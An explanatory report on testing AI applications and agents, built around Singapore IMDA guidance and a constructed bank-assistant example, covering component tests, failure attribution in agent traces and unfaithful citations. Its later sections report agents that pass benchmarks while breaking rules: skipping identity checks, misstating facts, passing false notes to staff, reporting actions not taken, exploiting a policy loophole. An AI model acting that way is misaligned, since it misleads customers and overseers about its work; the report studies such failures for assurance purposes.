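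This test can mislead when the failure is a data leak. The model may stop leaking only because, without retrieval, it has no customer records. The tester can instead paste an invented customer's record into the model's input, or measure how often the model tries to reveal the details, even if it gets them wrong. IMDA calls this frequency the compliance rate.

### Testing the model for bias

If an AI application treats groups of people differently, IMDA recommends running the same test cases on the model alone, with the same group labels and fairness measures. Suppose the bank has an assistant that recommends whether staff should approve small loans. The tester writes 500 loan applications in two versions that differ only in the applicant's gender and sends both straight to the model. The recommendation changes in 40 of the 500 pairs (8%).

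Some of those changes may be due to chance, so the tester should also send 500 pairs of identical applications. If the recommendations differ in 15 of these pairs, gender probably explains about 25 of the 40 changes. If the complete assistant shows more changes than chance would explain but the model alone does not, the bank should look for the cause in the assistant's other parts, such as retrieved examples of past decisions.

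The AI testing company Asenion built similar test cases for Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company whose tool scores job candidates. Asenion gave invented candidates the same interview answers but varied their gender and race. It then checked whether any group's outcome rate fell below 80% of the reference group's, a common warning sign of bias in American hiring. IMDA describes this only as a test of the complete tool, but a tester could run the same cases on the underlying model.

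Even if the model is the source of the bias, the bank should try other fixes before replacing it. IMDA suggests starting with the parts that developers can control more easily. Changing a setting such as temperature is easy but often not enough, and retraining is expensive and usually impossible with a rented model. The bank could instead tell the model in the system prompt to disregard gender, then run the 500 pairs through the model and prompt together. It should also compare the recommendations with decisions known to be correct, because a prompt that made the model reject everyone would also remove every difference between its recommendations for men and women.

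The bank could also use an input filter to delete gender from applications, and test the filter by checking the text that remains. But the filter might delete every "Mr" and "Ms" and miss a mention of maternity leave, from which the model could still infer the applicant's gender. The filter would then pass a test for explicit gender terms while the bias remained, which is why IMDA says that a test of the complete AI application may still be necessary.

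## Can failures be located in agents that act over many steps?

An agent may search records, move money and send emails during a single task. When a run fails, testers can often find a step where a different action would have led to success. To confirm this, they have to rerun the task from that step several times, which some applications don't allow. Reading the trace takes less work but gives weaker evidence.

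### How one mistake spreads

In a constructed example, the bank lets its assistant close deposits. A customer with two fixed deposits asks it to close the smaller one and move the money to her current account, which takes 12 steps. At step 3, the assistant selects the larger deposit. It then looks up the right terms, calculates the penalty correctly, asks her to confirm, closes the deposit, transfers the money and emails her the amount. Steps 4 to 12 are correct for the deposit it selected, but the customer has lost interest on a deposit she did not ask to close.

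An ordinary program often stops with an error message where the fault occurs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and that a bad early decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. A tester who starts with the customer's complaint might blame the email at step 12, even if the fault lies in an earlier step.

Coding agents can fail at later tasks because of mistakes they made in earlier ones. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites the ChainSWE benchmark, in which agents fix several bugs in the same program one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

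Later steps can also repair an early mistake. The bank's customer might notice the wrong account number when the agent asks her to confirm it. The agent may be less likely to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that presented models with the same wrong claim from different sources. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

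A tester can't locate a failure just by comparing the trace with a reference solution and blaming the first difference, because several paths may be correct. If the agent has to look up the customer's identity, balance, terms and tax status before it acts, it can do so in 24 orders. It may also choose a different order in the next run.

### Twenty steps at 99%

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and the task succeeds only if every step works. The success rate is then 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, assuming that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them.

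If the agent repairs half its errors in time, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage and the success rate rises to 0.995²⁰, or 90.5%. Errors may also cluster. If 1% of customers write so unclearly that the agent gets every step wrong for them, and it makes no errors for anyone else, each step still works 99% of the time on average, and 99% of tasks succeed. If instead no run contains more than one error, only 80% succeed.

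Without any repairs, the same reliability per step can produce a success rate between 80% and 99%, so the bank has to run complete tasks to find out its actual rate.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn a failed run into a successful one. If a run contains several, they choose the earliest. In their notation, Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected and all earlier steps unchanged. Step *t* is decisive if:

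Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

In the bank's failed run, selecting the right deposit at step 3 would have led to the right result. But suppose the confirmation message at step 6 read only "Shall I close your deposit?" Adding the account number there might also have prevented the failure. Step 3 is the decisive step under the definition because it comes first. The bank may still prefer to repair step 6, since a clearer confirmation would catch other wrong selections too.

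The definition also assumes that the steps after the correction are right. A real agent may make unrelated mistakes at steps 3 and 9, and correcting only step 3 would then not make the run succeed.

Some methods use rules to choose among the steps that may have caused a failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) has a model check whether an earlier step explains the problem and whether the agent later corrected the error. If several steps remain, the model should choose the first point at which the agent could no longer recover. These rules are sensible, but the model applies them by reading the log, so it is still predicting how correcting a step would have changed the outcome.

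### What readers find in a trace

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated most of the systems, and people carefully designed one, Magentic-One. The tasks were realistic questions that often required searching the web.

Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took them 84.3 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed these until they agreed. The labels are judgements about what a correction would have done, so they could still be wrong even though the experts agreed.

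The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the trace contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both types of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
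| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. Magentic-One has five agents, but its traces ran to as many as 130 steps, and all three methods almost never found the right step in the longest ones. Reading the whole trace was the best way to find the agent, but it was worse than guessing for finding the step.

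Methods that misdiagnose individual failures can still be useful when their results are combined over many runs. For Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer with a hundred failed runs could therefore learn which agent to work on first, even without trusting the diagnosis of any single run.

For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces from agents that searched for information or fixed software. Four annotators with experience in software marked 841 errors in the traces. Models had to locate each error and name its type, such as a wrong choice of tool. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on location and type together. Some traces were too long for a model to read in full.

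TRAIL tests whether a model can list errors, not whether it can tell which one caused the failure. The average trace contains between five and six errors, some as minor as printing a list in the wrong format. TRAIL also has no separate score for finding the responsible agent, so the 11% is not comparable with either of Who&When's best results.

Both sets of scores come from models that are now old, but newer benchmarks have their own problems. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. It includes only cases in which the inserted error made the run fail, so no expert is needed to identify where each failure began.

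Inserted errors can leave clues, however. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that surface features such as a step's position helped predict the labels in Who&When Pro. In runs by a system called ALFAgent, inserting the error left no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

A model could score well on such a test without analyzing the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore credits a method only if it beats the best of three rules that ignore what the steps contain: always choose the first, middle or last step. Any company selling a diagnostic tool should have to report this comparison.

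### Rerunning from the changed step

A trace alone can't prove the cause of an agent's failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier study of agent failures in which missing or faulty checks also appeared often in successful runs. Finding one in a failed run therefore doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

For an agent, a substitution test restores the application to its state just before the suspected step, replaces the agent's action and lets the same agent continue. This is better than restarting the whole task, which *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes as resource-intensive and hard to interpret, because the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

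One rerun is not enough here either. Suppose the bank restores its failed run to the moment before step 3 and selects the right deposit. Out of 20 continuations, 16 succeed. It then restores the run again, lets the agent select the wrong deposit as before, and continues another 20 times. Four succeed because the simulated customer notices the wrong account number. The effect of the correction is:

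success rate after the corrected action − success rate after the original action = 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points

If the bank had done only one corrected rerun, it would have had a 20% chance of wrongly ruling out step 3. Whether correcting a step "turns failure into success" is therefore a matter of degree, and the bank has to decide how large an effect makes a step decisive.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) follows the same principle by sampling a step again and measuring how the spread of outcomes changes. It tests this method only on synthetic cases with a known cause. In the most informative test on newer models, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulated the back office of an online shop, where small models handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Thirteen more recent models, most of them larger, then read 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and proposed one replacement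 action for each run.

The researchers restored each run, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, they also continued five times from the same point with the agent's own action. Grok 4.7's corrections raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points to 55.8%. The smallest gain among the 13 models was 32.3 points, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. For five of the failures, no model proposed a correction that ever worked.

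Many runs recovered without any correction. When the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

### One failure with several repairs

In one of these runs, an agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries. The run failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models disagreed about where to intervene.

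| Change | Successes after the change | Successes after the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a skipped order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (seven of the nine models that chose this step) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Changing the refund at step 42 made matters worse. Without that change, the agent succeeded three times out of five from the same point, presumably because it wrote a new, correct email.

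Steps 34 and 43 were both possible places to repair the run. Step 34 would be decisive under Who&When's definition because it comes first, but the evidence for it is weak. If the change had no effect and three of the ten continuations succeeded anyway, there would be a 1 in 12 chance that all three were among the five with the change. The bank would need more reruns before rebuilding anything based on this result.

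Canale and Soulis also compared how well each model repaired runs with how often it agreed with the other models. GPT-6 Astra chose the step favoured by the other models in 87% of the runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them. A benchmark that used the majority's choice as its label would have ranked GPT-6 Astra first. The researchers note that a successful repair need not occur at the original cause.

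This method works best on repeatable failures. The small agents produced 124 clear failures, but the researchers could use only 62 because the others did not recur reliably enough. They also tried a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which succeeded on 92% of its first attempts. Only three of its failures recurred in repeated attempts, and none was stable enough to use. As agents improve, more of their remaining failures may be one-off accidents. For those, the bank may have to measure how often each type of step goes wrong over many runs.

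### Restoring the same state

A rerun is reliable only if the agent's state is restored accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

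The saved files left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the original. A tester who compared only the five copies with each other would have missed the problem.

The experiment does not show how often this problem would change a diagnosis, because the final result was the same in every case and a fixed program replaced the language model. A bank that rents its model may be unable to reproduce a run exactly anyway, but it can still compare success rates over many restored runs, as in the example with step 3.

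The bank has to restore its accounts as well as the conversation. If the agent has already closed the larger deposit, editing the trace to say it selected the smaller one creates a situation that could never have happened. The tester has to restore the state from just before step 3, in a copy of the bank's systems with invented customers.

*DoVer* (2025) tests suspected causes of failure by changing messages or plans and resuming the run. Adding the necessary restore points to existing agent systems took considerable engineering, which may be why such tests are rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had a language model classify 41 papers on agent failures twice. It found only one paper in the first pass and three in the second that restored a working state partway through a run and continued with the same agent.

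| Method | Example of the cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts read the trace | About 27 minutes per failure | An informed judgement; experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels |
| A model reads the trace | About 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) for a whole trace, or 88,000 when reading step by step | A suspicion; in *ReplayRCA*, one model asked twice chose the same step 74% of the time |
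| Replay with a control | Ten continuations for each suspected step, plus a system that can restore a run | A measured effect of one change |

Testing every step of a 66-step run in this way would take 660 continuations. The bank can instead have a model read the trace and pick out a few steps that may have caused the failure, then replay only those.

### Singapore's advice on agents

The Starter Kit leaves agents to later editions, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) already includes advice on testing them. The framework refers organisations to the Starter Kit for tests of language models and adds the further testing that agents need. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and version 1.5 followed on 20 May.

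| Level | What IMDA recommends testing |
|---|---|
| Step | Whether the agent calls the right tool, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order; its reasoning along the way |
| Agent | Whether it completes the task, follows the organisation's procedures, asks for human approval when required, and copes with errors and unusual cases |
| Whole system | How agents behave together, for instance whether they compete, or what happens to the others when an attacker has compromised one |

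IMDA wants organisations to test an agent's entire workflow as well as its final output, whereas the Starter Kit recommends component tests mainly when outputs are poor. One reason to test the workflow is that an agent can complete a task through improper steps.

The bank should test the order of tool calls only where the order matters, such as whether the customer confirmed before the agent closed her deposit. The agent can validly make the four lookups in any of 24 orders, and a test that requires one exact sequence would fail 23 of them.

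IMDA suggests using fixed rules to check structured tool calls, and people or language models to assess reasoning. It also recommends repeating tests in realistic conditions and reviewing the whole run, because a pattern across several steps may not be visible in any single step.

Two cases in the framework show the difference between testing a whole system and looking inside it. In one, Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent system at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven user accounts and four areas of business data. It asked indirect questions about data the user was not allowed to see and compared the replies with those authorised users received. Such a test can reveal a leak, but the replies alone do not show which agent or tool caused it.

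In the other case, Google and Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. It often included personal details that the application did not need. According to its reasoning logs, it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed that it had to include everything it received. This suggests that a clearer instruction would fix the problem, but the team would have to add it and rerun the cases to confirm that the logged reasoning explains the behaviour.

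IMDA recommends logging each step so that organisations can find points of failure, but its advice on testing before release doesn't mention replay. It also suggests that agents could monitor other agents while they work. A model that is good at explaining failures afterwards may not be as good at this. On the same 62 failed runs in the simulated shop, GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it read each complete run and knew the run had failed. The gain was 30.6 points when it watched each run unfold and could intervene once. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake.

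## Does an application that passes still need component tests?

An application that passes its output tests still needs component tests if a hidden fault could do serious harm, or if events outside the owner's control could expose one. For a low-risk application, reading a sample of the successful runs may be enough. Researchers have found that agents broke rules in anywhere from a quarter to more than three quarters of their successful runs, but these counts include trivial violations as well as dangerous ones.

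### Four ways to pass with a fault

An assistant can answer correctly even when its retriever fails, because the model may have learned the answer in training. In the constructed test of 200 questions, retrieval failed on 40, and the assistant still answered 12 of those correctly. Those 12 make up 8% of its 150 correct answers, and the output test counts them as ordinary successes.

A second safeguard can also make up for a broken one. For example, the bank's output filter may remove account numbers that its input filter missed.

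An application can give correct output because two errors cancel out. Suppose the program that calculates penalties returns cents, although its manual specifies dollars. The system prompt also contains an instruction, left over from an earlier program, to divide every amount by 100. The assistant therefore correctly tells a customer who owes $150 that the penalty is $150. If an engineer fixes the program but leaves the instruction in place, the assistant will quote $1.50.

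An agent may also reach the right result through a forbidden action, such as closing a deposit without checking the customer's identity. A test that checks only the final state of each deposit will miss this if every customer in the test really owns the account.

| Hidden fault | Why the output test passes | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever finds the wrong page | The model remembers the right figure | The bank changes the figure |
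| The input filter misses account numbers | The output filter removes them | The bank loosens or replaces the output filter |
| The penalty program returns cents | An outdated instruction divides by 100 | Somebody corrects the program or the instruction |
| The agent skips the identity check | All test customers are genuine | A thief contacts the bank |

Running the output tests again after every change works when the bank knows that it is changing the assistant. It works less well when another department edits the terms for fixed deposits, or when the supplier updates the rented model without much notice. It doesn't help with the thief, because the assistant doesn't change when he arrives.

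### What the Singapore pilot found

IMDA's advice to look inside applications that pass draws partly on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were in Singapore. The applications had to be live or on their way to release, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just its model. Twelve of the applications served staff and five served customers or citizens. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

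One of the four recommendations in AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot is to "look under the hood", because testing outputs alone may not be enough. The report calls this necessary for agents. For other applications, it describes intermediate checks as best suited to high-stakes uses because they take extra effort. These checks also need access that testers do not always get. In four of the 17 projects, testers had trouble because they could not trace what happened inside the application in enough detail.

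The report's main example is an application at Changi General Hospital that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. The obvious test is to compare the final summary and recommendation with a medical expert's. The testing firm Softserve also compared the key facts the model had extracted from the reports with a correct list. It then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline and compared the result with the application's recommendation.

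Suppose a guideline sets the next examination after five years for patients with one or two polyps, and after three years for those with more. If the model reads four polyps as three, the recommendation is still correct. If it reads three as two, the patient waits two years too long. A test of recommendations alone would miss the first error, but a test of the extracted facts would catch it.

According to AI Verify Foundation, the extra tests gave the hospital more evidence about the quality of the summaries and could help explain poor scores. They also reduced the hospital's reliance on LLM judges, because ordinary programs could do the comparisons.

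In the second case, the firm Advai attacked Checkmate, a service that checks suspected scams and online claims in several steps. Advai knew what each step passed to the next and used that knowledge to refine its attacks.

Neither account reports how many faults the testers found this way, or whether output tests would have missed them. The organisers did not ask to see any test results. People who have used intermediate checks gave good reasons for them in the pilot, but the pilot does not show how much the checks add.

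### Right answers with the wrong citation

Research on citations comes closer to a measurement. Many assistants cite a document for each statement, and customers or auditors may take the citation as evidence of how the assistant got its answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then searches for a document that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper calls this post-rationalisation.

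Researchers tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer with citations, on questions people had asked a search engine. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. A model that chooses citations based on what the documents mean should ignore the added phrase.

Among answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document.

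These rates need a control, because a model may cite the altered document for reasons unrelated to the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with and without the added phrase on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model had already cited a document for another sentence, it cited that document again somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers. Without the added phrase the figure was 100%, so the phrase had caused none of these citations. The 55% for Command R+ may also include citations that the phrase did not cause, depending on how strictly Wallat and colleagues matched each citation to its phrase.

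For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the control rate was practically zero. Adding the words led the model to cite these documents for 14.0% and 14.8% of statements on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

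They conclude that such citations were never evidence of where the answer came from. This goes a little too far, because the model may well have used the Ledger article the first time, and the altered summary did contain part of the answer. The experiment shows that matching words can decide which document the model cites. Both studies measured citations, not the accuracy of the answers, so they cannot show what share of right answers had a wrong source.

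Rewarding correct final answers during training did not solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same model. Two followed the added words about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The study was large enough to detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement.

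A bank can run a more direct test by editing a copy of its terms so that early withdrawal costs a quarter of the interest instead of all of it. Wallat and colleagues point out that changing the relevant fact in a cited document should change the answer, unless the model switches to other evidence or its own memory. If the assistant still answers "all" and cites the edited terms, its answer does not depend on the document it cites. Customers may then get old figures the next time the real terms change, even though every answer is correct today.

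### Agents that succeed improperly

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) counts how often agents broke a rule in tasks they appeared to complete successfully. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent to change flights or shop orders. Scoring depends largely on whether the database ends in the right state. The researchers, who work for the travel technology company Amadeus, ran each task four times with three models.

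A run counted as a proper success only if it passed six further checks. The agent had to follow the company's rules, describe those rules correctly, report data accurately and have actually done what it said it had done. It also had to respect the customer's wishes and answer her questions. GPT-5 judged the six checks from the full record of each run.

| Model | Task | Successes | Proper successes | Share of successes with a violation |
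|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks also reversed a ranking. On shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by seven points on ordinary successes but trailed it by eleven on proper ones. A company choosing by the original score would have picked the model that broke more rules.

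In one run that passed, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed an ordinary membership, but transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The benchmark required only that the agent look her up and leave the database unchanged. The colleague might have given her compensation she was not entitled to.

In another, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that his flight left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. It then switched to a different payment method without asking him, but it passed because it had booked the right flight.

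These results only partly show that passing applications need component tests. The researchers inspected all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged, and they listed 178 violations in these runs. More than half (95) were false statements about the company's rules or data. A tester could catch many of these by comparing the agent's messages with the right answers, which is still output testing. The benchmark missed them because it checked too little of the output. But the customer never saw the false note about Gold membership, so to find that error, a tester has to read what the agent handed to its colleague.

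The inspection confirmed 124 of the 131 cases, so there were few false alarms. But checking the flagged runs cannot show how many violations the judge missed in the others.

Some apparent successes came from faults in the benchmark. In one, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a ticket and offered the simulated customer a new booking. She accepted, but her reply also ended the conversation before the agent could book the flight. The agent passed only because of this error, since the benchmark would have wrongly scored the legitimate booking as a failure.

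A second study, *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), reports an even higher figure, but that figure is weaker evidence about safety. The study introduces AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check each run against them. Of 58 runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

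In this model's runs, successful or not, 449 of the 723 violations were of a single rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. The agent broke this rule in 128 of the 140 runs, so it may explain most of the 83%. AgentPex also flagged an agent for telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", because the instructions prohibited subjective comments.

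The same tool found a far more serious problem in another model, o4-mini, which changed an account without the required identity check seven times. Sharma and colleagues counted these cases across all runs, not just the successful ones. A bank can't use a total that gives a missing identity check the same weight as a friendly remark. The researchers warn that developers will stop paying attention if a tool reports every small deviation alongside the dangerous ones.

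### Should a test grade the path or the result?

Some developers think testers should mostly avoid checking the steps an agent takes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that tests which require particular tool calls in a particular order break too easily, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises against a rigid tool sequence for complex tasks.

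The objection is a good one, because a strict test would fail correct runs, as it would if it required the bank's agent to make its four lookups in a fixed order. It could also fail a better model for finding a shorter route.

The usual reply is that some steps are part of safe behaviour. An agent that closes the right deposit without checking who is asking has behaved unsafely, even if the customer turns out to be genuine. Anthropic seems to accept this in its own guide, where the sample test for a refund agent requires a call to verify the customer's identity and limits the refund to $100. Google's alternative to a fixed sequence is to check whether the agent's chosen steps solved the problem safely, which requires a person or program to examine those steps.

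A defender of grading by results could still argue that the identity check doesn't require a test of the path. The tester can send an impostor, and if the agent closes a deposit for him, an output test will catch the wrong result.

Output testing can reveal a faulty component, but it can be slow to do so. In a constructed example, a bank's agent skips the identity check in 1% of conversations, at random. The bank runs 1,000 test conversations, 20 of them with impostors. The output test will probably miss the fault, because the chance that the agent skips the check for at least one impostor is only 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If the tester instead searches all 1,000 traces for the check, about ten will lack it, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99.99%. The impostors are still worth including, because an agent might perform the check and then ignore the result.

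An application can also violate some requirements without changing its output. If the bank's rules forbid an agent to open other customers' records, and the agent opens one but never mentions it, the customer sees no difference. Testers can't detect this violation from the replies alone, whatever test customers they use.

So the bank needs to decide which steps it requires. For each rule, it can ask whether it would object to the application breaking it even when the result was right. It would object to a missing identity check or confirmation, but not to an unusual order of lookups.

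The answer is less clear for a rule that the agent must use a calculator. Sharma and colleagues found 11 cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the arithmetic itself, and they ask whether that is a fault if the sum is correct. Such a rule is meant to prevent wrong sums, so the bank could test the agent's arithmetic on a few thousand sums and drop the rule if the calculator makes no difference. It cannot do the same with the identity check, because one thief who gets through could cost a customer her savings.

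An agent that finds a loophole is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it used a gap in the airline's policy to get the customer a better solution. Anthropic presents this as a limitation of the test, but an airline might disagree, because it may never have meant to allow that solution. Nobody can tell from the final result alone whether the agent was clever or out of bounds, so someone has to read the run and decide. Anthropic tells testers not to take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

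If a step is mandatory, the bank can enforce it in the tool instead of relying on the agent to remember it. For example, it can build the tool that closes deposits to run only after another program has confirmed the customer's identity. The agent can then choose its own path, and the tester can check this requirement in isolation by calling the tool without a confirmed identity.

### When to look inside

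Whether an application that passes still needs component tests depends mostly on how much harm a hidden fault could do. Suppose a component test costs $10,000 and the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that it will find a fault that would otherwise reach customers. The test is worth its price if the fault would do more than $100,000 of damage. A fault in an assistant that moves customers' money could easily do that much damage, but a fault in one that suggests names for office meeting rooms would not.

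Rare failures are another reason to test components, since an output test of ordinary size can easily miss them. A failure often requires two things to go wrong at once, as when the agent skips the identity check and the person asking is a thief. That combination may be too rare to appear in an output test, even though skipped checks are common enough for a component test to count.

The bank should also find out whether its good result depends on a single safeguard. In a hypothetical comparison, two assistants each receive 1,000 harmful requests, and no harmful answer reaches the user from either one.

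| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the model refuses | 990 | 500 |
| Harmful answers that the output filter stops | 10 | 500 |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers that would reach users if the filter broke down | 10 | 500 |

The output tests give the same results for both assistants. The traces show the difference without any extra runs, as long as the bank logged the model's answers before the filter screened them. The second assistant may still be fit for release, but the bank should test its output filter much more thoroughly and make sure the assistant shuts down if the filter stops working.

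A hidden fault is more likely to cause visible errors if the information an application relies on is expected to change. If the bank revises its terms every January, it should check now whether the assistant reads them or answers from memory. Answering from memory is less of a concern for a closed product whose terms will never change.

Finally, the bank may have to show afterwards how the assistant reached a decision, for instance when a customer disputes that she agreed to close her deposit. A correct balance does not show that anyone asked her. The bank needs a record of what the assistant asked, what she answered and which action followed, and it has to test whether that record is complete. It cannot safely rely on the assistant's own account instead. Cao and colleagues found runs in which an agent reported an action it had not taken, and the citation studies suggest that a model may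 name a source it did not use.

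## When should components be tested before the whole?

Engineers should test each component as soon as it exists, before the application is complete. They should also check an agent's permissions and test environment before its first complete run, because that run could do harm. IMDA's advice to test outputs first is for applications that developers have already put together, so it doesn't conflict with either rule.

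### From one piece of code to the finished product

Software engineers usually test in four stages. A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself, and an integration test checks whether several pieces work together. A system test checks the complete product. An acceptance test checks whether the product does what its owner and users need.

For the bank's assistant, a unit test could give the penalty program a deposit of $10,000 and compare the result with the correct amount. An integration test could check that the retriever's passages reach the model's prompt in full. A system test would send questions through the whole assistant. In the acceptance test, the bank would decide whether the answers are good enough for customers.

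Testing components first lets engineers find mistakes early, when little other code depends on them. Unit tests run in a fraction of a second and need no calls to a rented model. When one fails, the engineer knows where to look. A unit test would have caught the error in the penalty program, which returned cents instead of dollars.

Small tests of ordinary code also give the same result every time. Suppose the bank has 100 end-to-end tests, and each has a 2% chance of failing when nothing is wrong. Then 87% of runs will produce at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and engineers who run the tests after every change will soon stop paying attention to failures.

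*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) says unit tests work for all deterministic parts of an agent, such as tools, memory and knowledge bases. Deterministic parts always respond to the same input in the same way. A tester can add a document to the knowledge base and check that a search returns it, send the knowledge base an empty or very long query, or try to read another user's memory.

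### What a late discovery costs

In a hypothetical example, the program that splits the bank's documents into passages drops the last row of every table, so the retriever can never find a penalty listed in that row. The bank could catch this fault with a unit test during development or with the output test at release.

We assume staff time costs $100 an hour, the output test has 2,000 prompts costing 5 cents each to run and grade, and each day of delay costs $1,000. We also assume either test is certain to reveal the fault and the unit test needs no upkeep. The bank runs the output test once in any case, so the table leaves out the cost of the first run.

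| Cost | Found by a unit test | Found at release |
|---|---|---|
| Write the unit test | 4 hours, $400 | – |
| Trace the wrong answers to the program | – | 6 hours, $600 |
| Correct the program | 1 hour, $100 | 1 hour, $100 |
| Rebuild the knowledge base | – | 2 hours, $200 |
| Run the output test again | – | $100 |
| Check a sample of the new grades | – | 10 hours, $1,000 |
| Delay the release | – | 3 days, $3,000 |
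| Total | $500 | $5,000 |

Finding the fault at release costs ten times as much, but most of the difference comes from delaying the release. If the bank had set aside time for repairs and could still release on schedule, finding the fault late would cost $2,000.

The bank pays $400 for the unit test even if the program has no fault. If there is a fault, the test saves $4,900 ($5,000 minus the $100 repair), so it is worth writing if the chance of such a fault is above 8% (400 ÷ 4,900). Without the delay, the chance would have to be above 21% (400 ÷ 1,900).

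The unit test is probably more valuable than these figures show. The 2,000 prompts might not include a question about any of the missing rows, and customers would then be the first to find the fault.

### How the two orders fit together

The engineers test the components before running the output test at release, whereas IMDA starts with the output test. If the assistant fails, the tester then examines the components to explain the wrong answers.

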